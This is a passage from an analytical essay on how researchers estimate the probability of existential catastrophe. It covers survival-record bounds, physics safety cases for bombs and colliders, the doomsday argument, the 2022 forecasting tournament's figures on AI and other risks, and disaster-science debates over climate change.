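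The reasoning fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because then every observer has a long history and can't learn about the risk from it. The team finds such a fixed time implausible. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving that long is about one in 500 million, and anyone who accepts such luck should also allow a similar chance that science develops early. Archaeologists have found art and advanced tools in Africa from 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe, so the pace of development did vary.

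Other species provide a better check, since whether a mammal species died out ten million years ago has little to do with whether we are here to study it. Fossils suggest that mammal species die out at a rate of at most 1.8 per million years, and that a typical early human species lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Both figures imply extinction rates within the limit.

The method cannot estimate the risk from dangers that our ancestors did not face. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times the 1-in-14,000 limit. Natural dangers can also grow, since a disease that would once have killed one isolated group can now spread by air travel.

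### Calculations from physics

Scientists can sometimes assess an event that has never happened by using laws they have tested elsewhere, as Lalande did with comets. A well-known example is the calculation prompted by the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set it out in a 1946 report for the Los Alamos laboratory, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

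The burning could spread only if nitrogen nuclei in the air fused and released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. The three physicists assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than anyone had reason to expect, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Where the margin was smallest, however, losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, which they called disquieting. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and they argued that another form of energy loss would stop the reaction in any case. They did not estimate a probability of disaster.

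Particle accelerators raised similar fears. One was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, near New York, might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert every nucleus it touched into the same matter until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists answered that particles from space, many of them at higher energies than any machine can reach, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

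Cosmic rays hitting the Moon are not quite a fair comparison for a collider. Anything they make there flies off at great speed, but two beams that collide head-on can leave something nearly at rest, which has more time to react. A 1999 analysis addressed this by using cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Any strangelets they made would slow down and eventually fall into new stars, and astronomers would notice the effect on the number of exploding stars. The analysis put the chance of disaster below two in a billion for each year the collider ran.

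In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety case used to justify running it had ignored observer selection. Even if such disasters were common, anyone around to study them would live on a planet that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the age of the Earth. If planets were often destroyed, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion a year.

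### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Three researchers at Bostrom's institute used this episode to show that a safety argument can contain a flaw that experts miss. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, gives only the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

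P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, and the one in a billion in the report hardly matters. The overall risk is a thousand times the published figure.

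An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its calculations contain a mistake. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield between four and eight megatons, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Mistakes in calculation occur even when lives are at stake; studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1% to 2% of doses contain an error.

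A paper Ord later co-wrote with Snyder-Beattie and colleagues was published with a small error of this kind. It puts the chance of surviving 200,000 years, at a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, at one in 200 million, but its formula gives *e*⁻²⁰, or about one in 485 million. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which had raised fears about microscopic black holes. Physicists had offered three arguments for its safety, each a fallback if the previous one failed. Black holes of this size should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and any dangerous ones would already have destroyed the Earth, because cosmic rays would have produced them long ago and they would have got stuck inside it. If they were stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter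 or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. The physicists published no odds, although one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk cited in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

Nobody can be that sure of an argument. But Ord and colleagues' conclusion depends on the chance of disaster if the safety case is flawed, which they admit is hard to estimate. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety case has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. A physicist could reply that a flaw in the proof of safety is not a reason to expect black holes that destroy planets, and that the chance might be a billionth rather than a thousandth. Ord and colleagues use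 similar reasoning when they say that nobody need worry about dropping a pencil, because no plausible mechanism connects it with the end of the world.

The formula is therefore more useful as a warning against trusting tiny published probabilities than as a way to find the true probability. It also suggests using several independent arguments for the same conclusion, since they are less likely to all be wrong. Three decent arguments can justify more confidence than one that yields a very small probability.

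### The doomsday argument

Leslie's doomsday argument estimates how long humanity will last from the number of people born so far, roughly 100 billion, and requires no evidence about specific dangers such as bombs or black holes. If you can regard yourself as a random member of everyone who will ever live, there is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5%, so the total number of people will probably be less than two trillion. At about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that total in under 15,000 years.

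Leslie's version of the argument updates an estimate you already have. Suppose you start by thinking there is a 1% chance that humanity will end soon, after 200 billion people have been born, and a 99% chance that there will be 200 trillion. You are roughly the 100 billionth person born. That position is one of 200 billion in the short history and one of 200 trillion in the long one, so you are a thousand times as likely to occupy it if the history is short. The odds that humanity will end soon therefore shift from 1:99 to 1,000:99, and your estimate should rise from 1% to about 91%.

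The main reply is that you should also take into account that you exist at all. A history with a thousand times as many people gives you a thousand times as many chances to be one of them. This favours the long history by exactly as much as your place in the order favours the short one, so your estimate returns to 1%. Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, made this reply in 1992, and Bostrom later named its premise the self-indication assumption. Bostrom objected that the premise would let a philosopher be nearly certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains an enormous number of observers.

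The argument's answer also depends on what one treats as random. The astrophysicist Richard Gott treated the present moment, rather than a person, as random. On his reasoning, there is a 2.5% chance that we live in the last fortieth of human history. If humanity is 200,000 years old, there is therefore a 2.5% chance that it has less than about 5,100 years left (200,000/39). Beard and colleagues found that another author had used a doomsday argument to support a 20% chance of extinction within a century. They rate such arguments very low on everything except ease of use, but think they may help people choose a starting estimate before looking at evidence. Even a sound version would not help anyone decide which danger to work on.

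### Smaller disasters, chains and near misses

Some researchers extrapolate from smaller events. If the death tolls of past wars or epidemics follow a regular pattern, with large ones rarer than small ones by a steady factor, they can extend the pattern to tolls higher than any on record. But the pattern may not hold that far, and there are no data to check whether it does.

Another approach breaks a catastrophe into steps. In a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use, the analyst starts from the failure and works backwards to its possible causes. If there is a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, and a 1% chance that officers fail to recognise it, multiplying the two gives a 0.1% chance of a mistaken launch. This is right only if the steps are independent. If the alarm comes during a crisis in which everyone expects an attack, the officers are more likely to believe it, and the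 true chance is higher. Bayesian networks, a more elaborate version, allow for such connections, but someone has to supply a probability for each of them.

Near misses can help researchers estimate the risk of rare disasters. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that a century passes without a hit. After such a century, a researcher who counted only hits would probably conclude that the risk was zero. Counting asteroids that passed close by gives a better estimate.

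Using the same model does not guarantee agreement. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk that a laboratory studying modified influenza would start a pandemic, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million because they had interpreted the historical record differently.

### One philosopher's estimates

Most probability estimates for catastrophes caused by engineered pathogens or AI are judgements. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source on AI.

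Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are the most widely quoted. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural dangers other than disease combined. He warned readers not to treat the figures as objective, and thought each could easily be three times too high or too low.

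Only his estimate for natural risks can be checked against something other than his own judgement, and it is well below the limit of 1 in 870 per century derived from the survival record. The 1 in 10 for AI, more than half of his total, is one well-informed person's view. He gives reasons for it, but others who know those reasons arrive at very different numbers.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

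The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, tried to improve on individual opinions by having people with different kinds of knowledge argue with one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological dangers or existential risk in general. The other 89 participants were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead.

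Participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, they read another team's reasoning before making their final forecasts. The institute paid for accuracy and for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

Nobody in 2022 could pay forecasters for being right about 2100, because the outcome was not yet known. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had described slow feedback as one reason ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers.

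In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put the chances at 9% and 1%.

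Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, while superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The table compares the superforecasters' medians with Ord's estimates, which cover the period to 2120 and include catastrophes that leave survivors.

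| Danger | Catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural events | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All dangers | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas. Ord and the superforecasters disagree even about which danger is greater. Ord thinks engineered pathogens are about 33 times as great an existential threat as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. The superforecasters' figures for the separate dangers also add up to less than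 half of their total for extinction. Either they expected considerable danger from causes not on the list, or the gap is just a result of adding medians from different questions.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of debate hardly changed participants' forecasts. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence carefully. They think it more likely that people looked for support for what they already believed, because the result was unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

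Some participants blamed the format, in which they wrote comments on complicated subjects to near-strangers and often waited a week for an answer. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who took part were also not typical of their professions, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the gap between the medians may partly reflect who agreed to spend months on the project.

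The disagreement may also be partly about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, even some sceptics in the institute's later work saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within a thousand years.

### How the forecasts have fared

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

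This is limited evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So the superforecasters gave low estimates partly because they expected slow progress and partly because they doubted that a very capable AI could or would kill everyone, and a mathematics contest cannot test the second reason.

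The experts had an advantage on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions that had been answered. Both groups greatly overestimated the progress of green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individuals did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

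The institute had hoped to learn whose views on extinction to trust. It found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions by 2025 and their estimates of long-range risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has since started a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who began making roughly monthly forecasts about AI in November 2025. Regular short-term questions will show who understands the pace of AI much sooner than the tournament did, but they cannot show directly who is right about extinction.

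### Comparing the methods

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria. The ratings are informal and come from researchers in the field, but they follow a clear pattern.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday and similar arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
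| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Survey weighted by each person's record | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
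| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best methods for estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe are the hardest to use, and small institutes have mostly used easier but weaker ones. Prediction markets have the additional problem that traders can't collect on a correct bet on human extinction.

Beard and colleagues recommend structured elicitation. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons between rounds. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to famous colleagues, though a wish to agree can still bring their answers closer together. The tournament shared several of these features, but its participants did not reach agreement. Their differing answers may reflect what they believed more accurately than a forced consensus would have.

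They also complain that researchers in the field keep repeating weak or even discredited estimates when better ones exist. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* summarises their exchange with Seth Baum, who pointed out that more rigorous methods are harder to use. They accepted this but thought the field could easily improve both rigour and ease of use, for example by stating how uncertain each figure is.

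The American government's assessment is more cautious than Ord's. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which resulted from the 2022 law, covers the dangers listed in that law and estimates their likelihood and consequences only "where feasible". AI is the only new technology it includes. It concluded in 2024 that the overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade, except for the risks from asteroid and comet impacts and supervolcanoes. The direction of a risk is often easier to judge than its size. An arms race, for example, makes nuclear war more likely whether the initial chance was 0.1% or 5%.

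### Do the numbers mislead?

Pinker's complaint that such probabilities mostly record how confident someone feels has become stronger since 2018. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds rather than percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Answers that change this much with the wording hardly reflect a settled belief. Experts have thought about the subject more, so their estimates would probably vary less, but nobody has run the same test on them.

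The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a physicist can derive the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no established theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a figure such as 10% is a feeling expressed as a number. People may trust it as much as the insurer's or the physicist's estimate.

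The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and might prevent a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion in damage. A government that rejects it as not worth the money is acting as if the measure reduced the risk by less than one in 100,000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who tried to stop its 1986 launch had no large trials to draw on, but their managers still had to decide. On this view, rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

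This argument is right that a choice must be made, but it proves less than it seems. The government's refusal implies only a range of probabilities, from zero to one in 100,000, and some officials may refuse for reasons unrelated to expected value. The choice is also often the same across the whole range. For example, the experts in the tournament thought extinction from AI eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers among the dangers.

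A precise probability matters when estimates that informed people find believable would lead to different decisions. One such decision is whether to move money from work on nuclear war to work on engineered pathogens, since Ord and the superforecasters disagree by a factor of more than 200 about the relative danger of the two. Anyone who bases that decision on one set of estimates should know about the other.

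### What would count as a track record

A forecast that gives extinction a 1% chance this century can never be shown to be right, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to check it. Probabilities this small can only be tested with a large number of comparable forecasts. Suppose researchers collected forecasts of 100 unlikely and unrelated disasters, none of them fatal to humanity. The chance of seeing at least one would be 95% if each disaster had a 3% chance of happening, but only 32% if each had a 0.38% chance. A hundred such cases would therefore begin to distinguish people who think like the tournament's AI experts from people who think like its superforecasters.

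Testing forecasters on rare events such as bank failures and dam collapses would show who judges rare events well in general, but someone who did well could still be wrong about AI. Forecasts of smaller accidents with the technologies in question would be more relevant. If a model correctly predicts how often small pandemics or AI failures happen, there is more reason to trust it about larger ones, though the largest may have different causes.

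The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. The institute can then check whether the people who predicted well over eight years hold different views about extinction from the rest. If they do, there will finally be some evidence for preferring one group's estimates to the other's.

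## Single hazards or fragile systems? Climate change as the test

Ord's estimates and the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament both give each danger its own probability. Disaster researchers object to separating the dangers this way, whatever the figures are. Suppose that drought ruins several countries' harvests, their neighbours ban food exports, and two nuclear powers go to war over a river. If a table has one row for climate change and another for nuclear war, it is not obvious where to count the deaths.

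The fifth account places the field within disaster science and the study of complex systems, where researchers would start from systems such as the food supply or a river rather than from a list of hazards. This account explains only the field's later years. Early researchers mostly studied one danger at a time, as Jehn and colleagues also note, and ideas from disaster science became prominent only after the field had institutes and donors. Those ideas may still be a better guide to the dangers. Climate change is a good test because researchers who start from systems give it very different weight from those who start from single hazards.

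### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers like to say that there is no such thing as a natural disaster, according to Nathaniel Cooke's introduction to their work for effective altruists. An earthquake is a hazard. People are exposed to it if they live in an earthquake zone, and vulnerable if their houses would collapse in one. Builders can reduce that vulnerability by making stronger houses, even though nobody can stop the earthquake.

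Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply this reasoning to human extinction. They first presented the work at a Cambridge conference in 2016. They write

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

and explain that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", with exposure as the point where the two meet.

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" sorts vulnerabilities by how they come about. Some come with being alive, such as the need for regular food. Others remain because people do nothing about them, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids. People create some through carelessness, as when farmers worldwide plant the same few crops. States keep some on purpose. A country that is ready to launch its missiles on a warning, which may be false, accepts a risk of accidental war to make its threat believable.

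Cooke warns that the formula is not meant for calculation, and nobody has a unit for vulnerability. The multiplication is still useful because it shows that reducing hazard, exposure or vulnerability reduces the risk. Liu and colleagues accept an exception for disasters such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. Everyone would be exposed and nobody could be made less vulnerable, so only reducing the hazard would lower the risk.

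"Governing Boring Apocalypses" describes slow collapses with several causes, like those of many past civilisations. It warns that politicians may adopt a simple technical fix for a spectacular hazard and then neglect harder reforms. That could happen, but a government that pays for vaccine factories may equally become more interested in pandemics.

The United Nations briefing note *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (UNDRR, 2023) uses the same three terms. According to *What could go wrong?*, the note covers hazards that could combine with matching vulnerabilities and exposures to set off a chain of failures.

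### How a local failure becomes a global one

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) ask which critical system breaks down, how the failure spreads round the world, and why people did not prevent or limit it. Spread matters because a failed harvest in one region is not a global catastrophe. They call a system critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Their examples include human cells, the climate and the electricity supply.

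If people lacked the technology to deflect a large asteroid, wind would carry dust from the impact around the world, and the dust would block the sunlight that crops need. A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could damage the food system in the same way. Someone who studied the three hazards separately might recommend asteroid deflection, better volcano monitoring and disarmament. Comparing them shows that a food source that does not depend on sunlight would help after all three.

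The scheme can also distinguish cases that look alike. A pandemic that starts because nobody paid to monitor farm animals for disease calls for different policies from one that starts with a laboratory leak, even if the virus is the same. But the scheme contains no probabilities, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a measure which helps against several dangers may still be too expensive or too ineffective to deserve priority.

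To explain why researchers prefer some dangers to others, the lawyer Karin Kuhlemann (2018), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, calls some catastrophic risks "sexy" and others "unsexy". In Cooke's summary, a sexy risk, such as a hostile AI, belongs to a recognised discipline, strikes suddenly and involves impressive technology. An unsexy one falls between disciplines, builds up gradually and results from ordinary behaviour. People get used to each small deterioration and forget what used to be normal.

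Her main example, overpopulation, is an awkward choice because the mass famines that the Ehrlichs predicted did not happen and birth rates have fallen across most of the world. Climate change better fits her description of an unsexy risk, but thousands of scientists study it, and existential risk researchers write about it almost as often as about AI. If people neglect any part of the subject, it is the worst-case outcomes.

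### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, classify dangers by how people could stop them. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global, as when health officials contain an epidemic. Resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. To cause extinction, a danger has to get past all three defences, so its probability is

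*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The table uses invented figures.

| Case | *c* | *g* | *e* | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Better prevention halves *c* | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
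| Better response halves *g* | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Better resilience halves *e* | 20% | 10% | 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| All three halved | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 1 in 40,000 |
| All three a fifth higher | 24% | 12% | 1.2% | 1 in 2,900 |

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the risk of extinction, but equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects. Half a percentage point off *e* halves the risk, while half a point off *c* reduces it by only a fortieth. Money is therefore best spent wherever halving a probability costs least. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% and there is little anyone can do to lower it after the impact, so the money should go to deflection and food supplies. For most dangers, the cheap improvements to any one defence run out, so a large budget should cover all three.

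Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that they leave out interactions between the defences. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, may slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment.

They describe climate change as a "latent" risk if the climate is more sensitive than people realise, and as a "commons" risk if people know about the damage but fail to cooperate. It could also weaken the defences against other dangers. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. The collision would not have happened without a terrorist attack at another airport, which diverted so many flights to the one where they collided that aircraft could not use their usual separate routes on the ground.

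### Why the field ranked climate change low

AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that even Ord's low figure for climate change, 1 in 1,000, depends on it turning out much more severe than many people expect. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that it is hard to see how even very severe warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Both mainly considered whether warming itself could end civilisation. To kill everyone directly, heat would have to make even the coolest regions uninhabitable or end farming everywhere.

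Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, calls these the least convincing assessments so far. He repeats the objection that Ord's definition depends on people's values, but that objection doesn't show that the estimate is too low, since someone who counts only extinction could still arrive at 1 in 1,000 or less.

Kemp's other, better objection is that it makes little sense to ask whether climate change is an existential threat, because extinctions and collapses have usually had several causes. Suppose the figures in the last row of the table above describe nuclear war, and that warming makes a war, its escalation and the failure to recover from it each a fifth more likely. The probability of extinction then rises by 73%, even if the heat itself kills nobody, and an estimate of the direct risk from climate change would leave out this increase.

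The calculation doesn't show that warming has such an effect. Studies suggest that climate change can worsen conflict in places with weak governments and ethnic divisions, but nobody knows how far this applies to nuclear powers. The older approach doesn't rule out such effects either, since the formula by Sandberg and Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Bostrom's institute, can include them.

### *Climate Endgame*

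*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, August 2022) asked whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or even extinction. Its eleven authors included prominent climate scientists as well as researchers from the Cambridge and Oxford institutes. The paper defined extreme climate change as warming of at least 3°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100, and argued that scientists had studied it too little.

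"Climate Endgame" gives four reasons for concern about climate change. Climate change played a part in earlier mass extinctions and in the fall of some past societies. It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. It could put so much stress on food, finance and governments that they fail together. It could also leave humanity less able to recover from a separate catastrophe.

Some of the evidence that scientists neglect high temperatures comes from counting how often reports mention them. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) counted mentions of each temperature rise from 1.5°C upwards in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. They compared these counts with the probability of that much warming, estimated by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. At a carbon dioxide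 concentration of 700 parts per million (ppm), warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two thirds but received little more than 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10% probability and received under 1% of the mentions.

More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C, partly because governments had asked for a special report on that target. Leaving that report out made the gap smaller, but it remained. Very high temperatures were rarely mentioned, and many of those mentions had nothing to do with global warming. In one report, for example, a mention of 8°C referred to the temperature that suits salmon.

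The comparison has weaknesses too. Kemp co-wrote both papers. The gap is smaller at 550 ppm, the concentration the team expected if countries carried out their stated policies. Wagner and Weitzman's probabilities are for eventual warming, while most research describes the period up to 2100. In an online discussion of *Betting on the best case*, one of the study's authors conceded that newer estimates give a narrower range of warming, though with almost the same average. *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, a follow-up, found that the emphasis on lower temperatures began with the panel's fifth main report.

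A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health provides more direct evidence. Only 189 of them, or 9%, discussed extreme effects on health or wider crises such as famine, migration and war.

Kemp and colleagues proposed research on four subjects:

- how the Earth could change in the long run, including irreversible loss of ice;
- how warming could lead to mass death, mainly through famine, extreme weather, war and disease;
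- which weaknesses in societies would make the damage spread;
- how climate change would combine with other dangers, in what they call an "integrated catastrophe assessment".

They also asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change.

### The replies

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that such scenarios deserve study but thought they already received plenty of it. They counted mentions of scenarios rather than temperatures, and found that RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5 made up about half of the mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. Many experts now consider these two scenarios, which assume extremely high emissions, implausible.

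Both counts can be right. A researcher who studies crops under RCP8.5 may never write "4°C", so a search for temperatures would miss the paper. The same researcher may report lower yields without asking whether anyone would starve, so the paper would add little to what is known about catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues pointed out in their reply to Burgess that using a high-emissions scenario is not the same as studying extreme risk.

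Whether the IPCC exaggerates is still disputed. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, attributes part of the exaggeration to presenting the RCP8.5 emissions scenario as "business as usual". A 2026 study by Galiani and colleagues, quoted by The Spectator Australia, found that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers lean towards the severe end of its technical findings. Almost none of this shift came from choosing worst-case emissions scenarios. But the study compared the summaries for policymakers with the panel's technical summaries, so it does not show whether the underlying research relies too much on such scenarios.

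Burgess and colleagues also warned that fear of catastrophe can lead to bad policy. Frightening population forecasts contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries, and Sri Lanka's sudden ban on synthetic fertiliser in 2021 helped cause an agricultural crisis. Kemp and colleagues answered that research on nuclear winter had strengthened campaigns for disarmament, and that citizens should deliberate on how to respond to extreme risks.

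Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, feared that Kemp and colleagues' agenda would make people feel hopeless. They preferred work with communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people, small enough for trust and large enough to make a difference. Kemp and colleagues saw no conflict between this work and their agenda.

The disaster researcher Ilan Kelman pointed to earlier work that the paper had left out. In *Reply to Kelman*, Kemp and colleagues agreed that they had much to draw on, but said few of the earlier researchers had studied human extinction.

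Part of the reply to Burgess is a calculation that looks like Cotton-Barratt's formula but works the other way. Kemp and colleagues list five layers in which things could go wrong: human emissions, the Earth's response, the effects on people, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each has a 99% chance of a non-catastrophic outcome, the chance that at least one goes catastrophically wrong is

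1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

They assume that one failure is enough to cause disaster. If all five layers had to fail, the same figures would give a probability of one in ten billion. Neither assumption is realistic. High emissions harm people only through their effects, so a failure in that layer alone would not cause disaster. But a fragile society might collapse under moderate warming, so disaster may not require all five failures.

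Five failures with a 1% chance each cannot give more than a 5% chance of at least one, however the layers are connected. Kemp and colleagues add that the layers are not really independent, and they seem to think this makes the result worse. But if the failures tend to happen together, the chance of at least one falls, while the chance of all five rises, to as much as 1%. The calculation therefore cannot serve as an estimate until someone shows which combinations of failures would cause a catastrophe.

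### How likely is extreme warming?

Estimates of extreme warming depend on how much carbon dioxide people emit, how strongly the climate responds, and whether warming sets off further changes. Scientists describe the response by climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If *S* is the sensitivity and *C* the concentration in ppm, then approximately

eventual warming = *S* × log₂(*C*/280)

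where 280 ppm is the level before industrialisation. The table gives some results.

| Climate sensitivity | Eventual warming at 550 ppm | Eventual warming at 700 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 2.4°C | 3.3°C |
| 3°C (best estimate) | 2.9°C | 4.0°C |
| 4°C | 3.9°C | 5.3°C |
| 5°C | 4.9°C | 6.6°C |

The full warming takes centuries because the oceans heat up slowly, so these are not forecasts for 2100.

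In 2021 the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was likely (at least 66% probability) between 2.5°C and 4°C, and very likely (at least 90%) between 2°C and 5°C. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, still uses the 2.5°C to 4°C range. It notes that the narrower range makes catastrophic warming look less likely, but that feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost remain uncertain.

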